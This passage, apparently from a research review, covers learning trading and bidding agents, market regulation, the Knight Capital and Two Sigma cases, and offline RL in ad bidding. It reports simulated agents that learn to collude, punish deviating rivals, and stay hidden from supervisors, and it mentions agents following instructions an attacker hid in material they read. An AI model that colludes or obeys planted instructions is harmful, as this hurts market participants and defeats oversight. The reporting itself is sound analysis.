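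The stricter definition matters in practice because, if high profits depend on every trader failing to learn the best response, a firm with a better algorithm can take advantage of the others, as trader A does in the table when it earns $1,266. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that optimize badly. This is a serious objection to collusion through learning bias but a weaker one to collusion through punishment, which makes taking advantage of the others unprofitable. Dou and colleagues reply that the bias persisted across a broad range of learning and exploration rates.

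How much the programs explore also affects whether they collude. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites research in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. But Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

Training time is another problem. The pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and the trading programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion. At one trade per second during US market hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2022) argues that millions of interactions can happen very quickly in securities markets. Training is also slow partly because the programs use tabular Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic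 pricing* (2026) points out that Q-learning ignores how similar actions relate to each other, information that other algorithms can use.

Dou and colleagues add that firms train trading policies in simulators, where long training runs are practical. But a firm's simulator is unlikely to contain its competitors' actual programs. The 2025 review cites an experiment in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

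Critics also suspect that algorithms collude only when they are identical. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes research in which high prices are a by-product of that symmetry. Dou and colleagues also tested traders with different learning rates, but all of them used Q-learning. Theory suggests that the algorithms need not match. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites a result for two firms, one of which uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which over time does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the other firm maximizes its own revenue, prices approach the monopoly level without threats.

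### Deep networks and newcomers

Deep networks can learn to collude too. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, reports that deep Q-networks in a pricing game seemed to collude sooner than table-based programs but ended with lower profits.

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, tested deep networks on order execution. Two PPO agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps, and every sale lowered the price for both. Each agent saw the price history and its own trades but not the other's. The researchers trained ten pairs for 40,000 rounds each, or 400,000 decisions per agent, far fewer than the table-based traders needed. In all ten pairs, both agents had lower costs than under competition but higher costs than if both had sold equal amounts at every step.

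The researchers then trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the original agents' average selling schedule, and it found a more profitable schedule in every run. Next, they forced one of the original agents to start with the new agent's first trade. The other original agent responded by selling faster from the second step to the fifth, which lowered the price while the first agent still had units to sell. In every run, this cost the first agent more than it had gained. Retaliating barely changed the other agent's average payoff.

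This is good evidence that punishment does not depend on slow, table-based learning. But the simulation had almost no random price movement, so the price revealed the other agent's trades almost perfectly. Dou and colleagues' results suggest that such punishment would weaken in a noisier market. The newcomer also trained against a schedule that could not react, whereas a real entrant would face opponents that can retaliate. That entrant might undermine their restraint or learn to adopt it.

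### Agents with different goals

Learning agents can also cause harm collectively without colluding, for example by all selling in a falling market. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three types of trader on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The arbitrageur's reward penalized volatility and frequent trading. The manipulator, a rough stand-in for abusive trading, earned a bonus for changing its position often, and the herd-follower earned a bonus for following recent price trends. The researchers trained each type with DQN and with REINFORCE, which adjusts action probabilities directly.

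An hour counted as stressful if a strategy lost more than 2%. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest spells of stress, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. Arbitrageurs had the steadiest risk-adjusted returns, although their returns were also the most volatile. These findings rest on one training run per configuration and on visual inspection of charts. On two of the three currencies, the REINFORCE arbitrageur learned to hold nothing. Each agent also traded alone, at prices it could not affect, so the study cannot show how the three types would influence each other or the market.

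A companion paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), models that influence mathematically. Herd-followers buy after a rise and sell after a fall, and traders of the opposite type do the reverse. When their orders move the price by as much as one standard deviation of the news, a fall continues into the next period 84% of the time if herd-followers dominate and 16% of the time if the opposite type does. Falls therefore last an average of 6.3 periods in the first case and 1.2 in the second. A herd-follower's own stress lasts at most two periods, because it sells half its maximum holding after each fall and soon has nothing left that could lose value. Judged by its own results alone, it would seem to cause only brief trouble, even though it prolongs the market's falls.

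The same learning rule can also lead to opposite results depending on how traders start out. In one simulation, profit-seeking traders could trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. When 15% of them started by trading with the herd, nearly all ended up staying out, but when 40% started that way, 98% ended up trading with it. In the second case, the average fall lengthened from 2.6 to 3.6 periods.

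### What a supervisor has to watch

A firm that reviewed one of the colluding traders would see moderate orders and steady profits, with no instruction to cooperate and no messages to rivals. Retaliation would look like ordinary aggressive trading after a price jump. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, concludes that no single firm's records can reveal herding or collusion. Reading an agent's stated reasoning is not enough either. In one experiment the survey describes, the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

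A supervisor therefore has to monitor the whole market as well as each agent, and choose the right statistics. In Aldridge's model, a market dominated by herd-followers has the same volatility, trading volume and frequency of large losses as one dominated by the opposite type. A supervisor can tell them apart by counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row. If the traders' orders move the price by a tenth of the news's standard deviation, about 2,700 observations are enough to identify the type with at most a 5% chance of error. In the real cryptocurrency data, however, large falls clustered together even though there was no significant sign of herding from hour to hour. Aldridge attributes this to alternating calm and turbulent periods, which the model leaves out.

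Collusion is harder to detect. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that tests for punishment can miss cases where Q-learning programs keep prices high without it. A supervisor could instead compare traders' profits with the competitive level, but Dou and colleagues could calculate that level only because they had built the market.

Remedies can also backfire. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity may prevent punishment but strengthen the learning bias. One proposal for disrupting coordination in retail pricing is to add random noise to the data that algorithms share. This could have a similar drawback in trading, because increasing random trading strengthened the bias in Dou and colleagues' simulations.

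### Evidence from real markets

No one has publicly shown that learning agents have colluded in a real financial market. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and the survey of language-model agents finds that few studies observe agents trading together in live markets.

The closest field evidence comes from retail prices. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* cites a finding that margins at German gas stations rose by 9% to 28% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. According to research cited in *Learning to Charge More*, margins rose only in markets with more than one station, which is consistent with the algorithms weakening competition. Researchers cannot tell from these data which feature of the algorithms or the market raised the margins, and there is little evidence that firms set prices with Q-learning. In finance, public trading data do not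 show what kind of trader placed each order, so researchers cannot easily make a similar comparison.

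## Legal duties to control trading algorithms

A firm that lets a learned policy trade has to follow the same rules as a firm whose engineers wrote every instruction by hand. In the European Union, most of the detailed duties come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The closest US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, which applies to brokers that send orders to exchanges, and neither it nor RTS 6 mentions machine learning.

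The EU rules apply whenever a computer decides part of an order, such as its timing, price or size. They still apply if a trader approves each order, because the algorithm has set the terms, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The rules therefore cover an execution policy like RBC's Aiden, but not a portfolio agent that only suggests investments to a manager who then trades without an algorithm.

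### Testing before launch

Before a firm launches or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it needs a documented testing method and approval from someone designated by senior management. The tests must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run them separately from its live systems and check that the algorithm communicates correctly with the exchange. It must also set limits for the launch on the number of instruments, the size and number of orders, the positions and the trading venues.

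These tests can reveal a misread data feed, an order in the wrong units or a network that outputs the same action regardless of its inputs. They are weaker at finding unintended behavior in unusual conditions. Engineers can read a hand-written rule line by line, but they usually check a network by running it on examples, and it may act differently in situations the examples left out. If the firm tests a policy in the simulator that trained it, the policy can pass by exploiting the simulator's errors. A small launch reduces some of these problems, but small orders barely move prices, so it reveals little about market impact at full size.

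The regulation also requires a yearly stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test checks whether the firm's systems can cope with the load, so a policy that sells heavily into a falling market could pass it.

### Limits on orders

Every order has to pass automatic checks before it reaches an exchange. The European Commission's list includes the controls below.

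| Control | What it can stop | What a faulty policy could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | A bid of $60 for a share that trades at $50 | Pay slightly too much all day |
| Maximum order value and volume | One order for a million shares instead of a thousand | Send many smaller orders |
| Message limit | A flood of orders and cancellations | Trade in the wrong direction at a normal pace |
| Limit on repeated executions | A strategy that keeps running in a loop | Make one bad decision on each client order |

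A firm must also cap its market and credit risk, which stops a series of small orders once the total exposure gets too large. When an algorithm splits up a client's order, ESMA expects the firm to also compare the running total with the original order. Without this check, if a client wants 10,000 shares and the maximum order size is 1,000, a policy stuck in a loop could buy 50,000 shares in 50 permitted orders. ESMA distinguishes between *soft blocks*, which warn a trader who may then proceed, and *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override alone or get around by splitting the order.

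These limits work equally well whether a person, a formula or a neural network chose the order, so they are the most dependable legal controls on a learned policy. However, they do not protect against a policy that trades badly within them. If a policy overpays by 0.05% on $100 million of orders a day, its clients lose $50,000 a day, or $12.6 million over 252 trading days, even if no order is unusual. Brokers have a separate duty to seek the best result for clients, but detecting a 0.05% loss takes a statistical comparison over thousands of orders.

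### Monitoring and the kill function

The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time while it trades. Their system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange, and the firm must know which algorithm sent each order.

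An alert within five seconds gives staff a good chance of stopping a policy whose behavior changes suddenly, but the policy keeps acting until they respond. A policy that acts ten times a second can take 50 actions before the alert appears, and another 600 if someone needs a minute to respond. The kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so the firm keeps whatever the policy has already bought. Stopping the policy may also leave clients with half-finished orders, and the regulation requires a plan for managing them.

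Firms must also run automated surveillance that generates alerts about possible market manipulation by the next trading day. This can detect a policy that has learned to place and cancel orders to mislead other traders. It would probably miss the collusion that researchers have produced in simulations, where each trader's orders looked ordinary.

### Yearly validation and retraining

A firm's risk managers must review its algorithms, approval procedures and emergency plans every year and report what they find. Internal auditors check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any faults identified in it. The review can expose missing documents, outdated limits or a kill function that nobody has tested. If the firm retrains its algorithms often, the report soon becomes out of date, so the reviewers also need to assess how the firm trains each version and decides whether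 to accept it.

Between these yearly reports, a firm has to review and record every *material change*. The regulation does not specify whether retraining counts, and retraining can change a policy's behavior without changing the code. ESMA now lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody tests. For example, if each weekly update raises the average order size by 1%, orders are 68% larger after a year. A firm can catch this by comparing each new version with the last one that passed the full tests, rather than with the previous week's version.

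The briefing is not binding, so a firm could still treat routine retraining as minor. Continuous learning, as RBC's patent application describes it, would be harder to fit into these rules.

### The US rule and Knight Capital

The market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders and to stop trading that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule covers customers' orders as well as the broker's own, so a broker's limits also apply to a hedge fund's learned policy. Unlike the EU regulation, the rule has no detailed list of tests for an algorithm, but the SEC has used its general requirement for risk controls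 to penalize careless software deployment.

The SEC first enforced its market access rule against Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The software that failed was written by hand. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an update of the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter used to stop Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. In July 2012, a technician mistakenly installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers.

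When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer detected when orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others. It lost more than $460 million.

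Knight had several safeguards that could have reduced the damage:

- Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.
- A price limit applied to many orders but not to those that arrived before the opening, which included all 212.
- The account where the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the router. At the morning's average pace, the account would have reached that limit in about a second.
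- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Staff then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. A firm that plans to return to an earlier version when a learned policy malfunctions could make the same mistake, so it needs to keep testing that earlier version. Knight also had no clear instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

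In the yearly review, Knight's staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router itself failed. In October 2011, leftover test data had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, and Knight had responded by fixing that specific error. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

### Two Sigma and the parameters of live models

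Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, lost control of its models through unauthorized changes, not a software fault. The SEC's order of January 2025 found that employees had recognized weaknesses by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. People who built models could change the stored parameters of models already guiding trades. One employee changed more than a dozen models without permission, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the harmed funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

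The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) identifies the employee as Jian Wu and alleges that Wu manipulated the models to gain millions of dollars in pay. Wu also faces criminal charges. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the indictment accuses Wu of making further changes to hide the earlier ones after Wu's employer uncovered the scheme.

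Learned policies are especially exposed to this kind of tampering because their behavior is stored almost entirely in parameters. Anyone who can overwrite the parameter file can replace the policy, and reviewing the code would not reveal the change. Order limits would not help if the altered policy made trades of normal size. The EU regulation addresses the risk more directly by requiring firms to identify everyone with critical access to their systems, limit how many people have it and monitor what they do. A firm can also calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved parameters and refuse to run a policy that does not match it. This check protects against secret changes only if the people who can alter the policy cannot also alter the fingerprint.

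In the Two Sigma case, the SEC relied on investment advisers' duties to protect their clients, adopt written compliance policies and supervise staff. The case did not involve the market access rule because Two Sigma was acting as an adviser. A US firm's obligations for the same learned policy therefore depend partly on whether it is a broker, an adviser or a bank.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

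The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), provides the most detailed recent evidence on how firms apply these rules. It covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls to check orders before they reached the market. Many ran those checks on an internal server, so that an order that failed could not leave the firm.

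The weaker areas matter more for learned policies. Some firms tested their algorithms in simple simulations or on a narrow range of market conditions. At some firms, compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge traders, and some users of vendors' algorithms did not understand how the algorithms had been developed. Most firms had a clear definition of a material change, and some checked whether staff had wrongly classified a change as minor. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, shows that the regulator required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved. The review does not report how many of the ten firms used machine learning, and it covered too few firms to give a failure rate for the industry.

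The Bank of England supervises banks' algorithmic trading through its Prudential Regulation Authority, which set out its expectations in its 2018 statement SS5/18. The consultancy Grant Thornton argues in *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls* that the FCA now effectively holds trading firms to standards comparable with those for banks. The Bank is also considering more autonomous systems. In September 2026, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden discussed in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* how regulators could encourage innovation while protecting financial stability.

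After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, EU supervisors jointly reviewed firms' controls on orders. ESMA's February 2026 briefing, which followed the review, reports that most firms had the required controls but set and managed them in very different ways, and not always robustly. Compliance staff already have a duty to understand in general how their firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions, which could be demanding for firms that use neural networks. The briefing does not set a technical standard for the explanation. A chart of the inputs that influenced a trade might satisfy a supervisor, although it cannot show that the trade was sensible.

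### US guidance on model risk

US banks have also had to consider *model risk*, the danger of losses from a faulty or misused model. From 2011, the main guidance was the Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7, which called for independent validation, continuing monitoring and "effective challenge" by people with enough knowledge and authority to question a model.

The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators withdrew that guidance on April 17, 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps much of the same approach and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to a summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should match their validation and monitoring to each model's complexity and purpose, challenge models independently, and oversee outside vendors.

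Supervisors have much less power to insist on validation. *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (regreport.info, 2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank that skips validation could still face action if the result breaks a law, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

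The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. An execution policy trained with PPO most likely counts as an ordinary AI model, because it generates no text and chooses from a fixed set of actions. However, reinforcement learning researchers call any such policy an "agent", which makes the boundary less clear. A language model that picks its own trades would fall outside the guidance, even though its behavior is usually harder to predict.

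### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* uses. In finance, these include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. Trading is not on the list, as ESMA confirms, but the list is open to review every year. A trading system that deals directly with members of the public may have to tell them that they are interacting with AI.

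Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, therefore does not apply to a bank's execution policy or a fund's portfolio agent. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. If the EU added trading to the list of high-risk uses, the requirement that overseers can stop the system would change little, because trading firms already need a kill function, but the requirement that they can interpret its output would be a larger change.

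An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay does not affect trading algorithms, which remain subject to the 2017 regulation.

### Trading agents for retail investors

Professional firms have risk teams to carry out these duties, but individual investors do not. On May 27, 2026, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to accounts for trading shares. It soon added options trading, and in July it announced cryptocurrency trading. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists similar products from Public, SoFi and Coinbase, all introduced between March and June. Customers typically connect general-purpose language models, which, unlike execution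 policies, are not trained on a trading reward.

Robinhood keeps the agent's trades in a dedicated account, notifies the customer of every trade and lets the customer disconnect the agent at any time. The separate account can limit losses if the agent cannot borrow or take on obligations larger than the balance. The notifications arrive after the trades, so they help only if the customer reads them quickly and recognizes a mistake. Robinhood states in its terms that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents, and that customers bear all the risk of the trades.

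Seven Democratic members of the House questioned this arrangement in a letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked 13 questions and requested answers by July 31. They asked whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's legal obligations, when an agent's developer has to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC requires limits on orders, records of transactions or approval of trades. They also asked whether the SEC had studied the risk of agents acting on false information or on instructions that an attacker had hidden in material the agents read.

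The broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange must already screen it under the market access rule, but that rule is meant to prevent erroneous orders and excessive financial exposure. An order that puts a retiree's savings into one volatile share could pass every check. A human adviser who recommended the same trade would have to consider the customer's interests. The lawmakers asked the SEC, among other questions, whether anyone owes the customer that duty when an outside agent makes the choice.

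St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders expect their jobs to be safe for some time, because AI agents could go rogue and human relationships are valuable.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins argues that a regulator "too inclined to treat novelty as inherently suspect" can suffocate innovation. The enforcement record gives this view some support. Knight broke an existing rule, and a working link between its limits and its router would have prevented most of the loss. People at Two Sigma knew about its weaknesses for years before the firm acted. In both cases, better compliance would have done more than a new rule about AI. Rules that do not depend on a particular technology also stay useful when firms change the technology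 they use.

Supporters of stricter rules can point out that the existing ones depend in places on judgment or goodwill. Retraining can produce a materially different policy, yet the EU's clearest statement on retraining is non-binding, and US supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring the model-risk guidance. If a rule required full testing after every update, firms might retrain less often and keep using policies that no longer suit the market. A narrower duty to record the version behind each order, and to test any version whose behavior differs enough from the last approved one, would address much of this weakness while discouraging retraining less.

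Limits within each firm also do little about risks that arise between firms. Foster and Sherman warn that agents trained on similar data could make the same trades and amplify a crash. Exchanges can pause trading after a sharp price move, whatever caused it, so regulators already have some defense against sudden herding. Pauses would not help against policies that learn to compete less, because their harm builds up gradually through slightly worse prices in a calm market.

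The case for new rules is strongest for trading agents used by retail customers. A bank has to test its algorithm, monitor it and name the person who approved it. When a customer connects an outside agent, the broker disclaims responsibility for supervising it, and Foster and Sherman point out that the agent's developer has largely operated outside securities regulation. Only the customer is left to supervise the agent, and the customer usually has the least ability to test it.

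## Bidding with advertisers' budgets

Companies that advertise on Facebook or Taobao rarely choose each bid themselves. They give the platform a budget and a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible in a week, and its software bids for them whenever a user is about to see an ad. The platform owns the software that spends the advertiser's money and also receives that money, whereas a retail investor can at least connect a trading agent from an outside developer.

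An *impression* is one showing of an ad. In a simple auction, the highest bidder wins the impression and pays the second-highest bid. The software predicts what each impression is worth to the advertiser, mainly from the chance that the user will buy something, and bids that value times a multiplier that stays the same for every auction in a given minute or hour. The learned policy controls only this multiplier. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single multiplier would be enough for an advertiser with a fixed budget, but nobody knows the right one in advance because traffic keeps changing.

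The budget makes bidding a sequence of decisions. Suppose a shop has $100 for the day, and each sale costs $5 of advertising in the morning but $2 in the evening. A policy that spends everything by noon gets 20 sales, while one that waits until evening gets 50. A policy that waits too long ends the day with money unspent.

### How Meta tuned its existing controller

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used neural networks to improve its bidding software without deploying the networks themselves. The existing software used a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers to set a new bid for each campaign every minute. Meta wanted to keep the formula because advertisers prefer a bidding method they can understand and because mistakes are expensive.

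The paper illustrates the idea with a simpler formula, a feedback controller:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}} + k_1 e + k_2 E$$

Here $b$ is the bid level, $e$ measures how far spending is currently behind schedule, and $E$ is the sum of all values of $e$ so far. If half of the day's opportunities have passed but the campaign has spent only 40% of its budget, then $e = 0.10$. If $E = 0.30$, $k_1 = 0.5$ and $k_2 = 0.1$, the bid level rises from 1.00 to 1.08. With $k_1 = 1$, it would rise to 1.13. Training does not change the formula, but searches for better values of numbers like $k_1$ and $k_2$.

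Meta first needed records of what happens when bids differ from the usual ones. For two weeks, on a small share of traffic, it added random noise to each bid:

$$\text{bid} = F_w(s)\,\bigl(1 + \text{clip}(\varepsilon, -0.5, 0.5)\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.05^2)$$

$F_w(s)$ is the controller's normal bid in state $s$, and $w$ is its list of adjustable numbers. About 95% of the noisy bids fell within 10% of the normal one. The clip limited changes to 50%, or ten standard deviations, so it would almost never have taken effect. Even this mild noise lowered performance by about 0.5%, which was close to the most Meta would accept. If the company added the noise to 5% of traffic, a later gain of 0.17% on all traffic would make up for the loss in about two days. The resulting records covered about 200,000 week-long campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions.

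The developers then built an actor-critic system around the controller. The controller supplied the actor's average bid, and a small network set how widely the actor varied its bids around that average. A second network, the critic, would never run in the live system, so it could use information unavailable to the controller. Meta trained the critic alone for 300,000 steps, then began adjusting the controller's numbers to raise the critic's estimates.

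### The penalty on untried bids

To keep the critic from overestimating bids that hardly ever appear in the records, Meta used a version of conservative Q-learning. It adds a penalty to the critic's training error:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \mu}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the noisy policy that produced the records, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the critic's highest estimate for any bid, and the second is the critic's average estimate for the bids that $\mu$ makes.

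Suppose the critic estimates that the normal bid is worth 10 and that a bid 40% higher, which almost never occurs in the data, is worth 13. If these were the only two bids, the first term would be 13.05 and the second about 10, so the penalty would be about 3 times $\alpha$. Lowering the estimate of 13 to 10 would cut the penalty to 0.7 times $\alpha$. If the data contained plenty of evidence that the higher bid was worth 13, lowering the estimate would increase the ordinary training error, and the estimate would fall much less.

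The standard method applies the penalty across all possible bids, but Meta applied it only to bids within 50% of the normal one. Suitable bids vary by several orders of magnitude between campaigns, so most possible bids would be unreasonable for a given campaign.

### Choosing a version and testing it live

Training produces a series of versions of the controller, and the developers could not tell from the records which was best. Live tests could identify it, but they are slow and many teams at Meta share the available slots. The developers therefore tried the procedure in a simulator with 100 types of campaign, scoring each version on 1,000 simulated campaigns. With little or no penalty, performance swung abruptly during training. With $\alpha = 1$, the controller barely changed. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the gain stayed above 0.5% from 400,000 training steps onward, so any later version would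 have been a reasonable choice.

Meta then trained the controller on the real campaign records with $\alpha = 0.1$ for 600,000 steps, settings it had chosen using the simulator. This approach assumes that training is about as stable on real data as in the simulator.

Meta deployed only the tuned controller and discarded both networks. Two week-long live tests, each covering about 50 billion impressions, compared the tuned controller with the original.

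| Live test | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | +0.17% | +0.05% to +0.30% |
| After launch, with the old controller as the test version | +0.16% | +0.03% to +0.27% |

Meta calls the second experiment a "back-test", but it ran on live traffic rather than historical data. The two results agree closely, so the gain is unlikely to be due to a lucky week. It is less than a third of the gain in simulation, however, and could be as small as 0.03%. Both tests used the same trained controller, so they do not show how much the result would vary if Meta repeated the training.

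The design makes oversight easier because engineers can compare a couple of dozen old and new numbers, plot how the controller would bid in any situation, and restore the old values if something goes wrong. They have less insight into why the new values are better, because those came from a critic that no longer runs. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of this cautious approach. The policy can never be better than the best version of the old formula, and training on records is reliable only while the new policy stays close to the old one.

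### Alibaba's agents and the effect of competition

Meta's training treated rival campaigns as part of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier system at Alibaba in which many learning agents competed in the same auctions. Each ad had its own deep Q-network. Once an hour, the network read the ad's remaining budget and the last hour's statistics, then chose one of 100 levels for the bid multiplier. The reward was the value of the resulting purchases.

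The hourly schedule guarded against distribution shift. An agent that made a separate decision for each auction produced 250% more purchases per unit of spending than the incumbent on the day it was trained on, but 10% less on another day. The hourly agent produced 120% more on the training day and 99% more on the other. Individual auctions are too random to repeat from day to day, while hourly totals follow a similar pattern.

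Zhao and colleagues trained this system in a simulator built from auction logs, although Rawat describes it as learning online. The logs contained every bid, so the simulator could compute who would have won with a different bid. It had to rely partly on predictions to estimate whether users would then have bought something.

| Reward | Ten ads, simulated | Ten ads, live | 1,000 ads, live |
|---|---|---|---|
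| The ad's own purchases | +98.7% | +35.0% | +6.3% |
| Its own purchases plus those of all the ads | – | – | +13.0% |

The figures are gains in purchases per unit of spending, compared with Alibaba's existing keyword bids. Results for individual ads varied much more than the averages suggest. One ad gained 39% in the simulator and lost 10% when the same method ran live.

The ten ads shared no keywords, so they did not bid against each other. Among 1,000 ads, competition could explain much of the drop from 35% to 6%. If two shops each bid $1.00 for similar clicks, each wins about half of them and pays $1.00 per click. One shop can win nearly all the clicks at the same price by raising its bid to $1.50, but if both learn to do this, each is back to half the clicks and pays $1.50 for each one. An agent rewarded partly for everyone's purchases has less reason to take a click from another ad that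 would have made the sale.

Zhao and colleagues say only that competition "could be" the reason. The 1,000 ads were also a different group from the ten and may have been harder to improve. The comparison between 6% and 13% is better evidence because it covers the same 1,000 ads, but the test lasted one day and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

### Why a policy is hard to judge before it acts

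Bidding records show only what happened after the old policy's bids. Off-policy evaluation uses them to estimate how a new policy would have done. The simplest method, *importance weighting*, counts a record more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to make the same decisions. For record $i$, with $T$ decisions and total return $G_i$,

$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \rho_{i,t}, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

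Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\mu$ is the old one and $n$ is the number of records. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. A controller that always makes the same bid in the same situation does not meet this condition, which is one reason to add noise to its bids.

The weights multiply over time, and this causes the main difficulty. Suppose the old policy chose between a high and a low bid with equal probability, while the new one bids high 90% of the time. Each high bid multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each low bid by 0.2. After ten decisions, a record with only high bids has a weight of 357, while one with five of each has a weight of 0.006. A few rare records then determine the whole estimate. The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted records would be about as informative:

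$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

| Decisions in each record | Largest possible weight | Approximate effective sample size from 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 610 |
| 5 | 19 | 84 |
| 10 | 357 | 7 |
| 20 | 127,482 | 1 |

The same calculation may explain why Meta could not pick a controller this way. If a new controller bid just 1% higher than the old one, with the same random noise, the effective sample size would shrink by about 4% with every decision. After 305 decisions, 200,000 campaigns would give an effective sample size of about one. At one decision a minute, that would take about five hours, and the campaigns ran for a week.

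Capping the weights makes estimates steadier but biases them. YouTube caps the weights when it trains part of its video recommender on logged choices. Rawat reports that raising the cap from about 20 to about 148 reduced users' viewing time by 0.52%.

Another approach, the *direct method*, uses the records to train a model $\hat Q$ of each action's value and then applies the model to the new policy's actions. It avoids weights, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model and uses weights only to correct its errors. It works backward from the end of each record:

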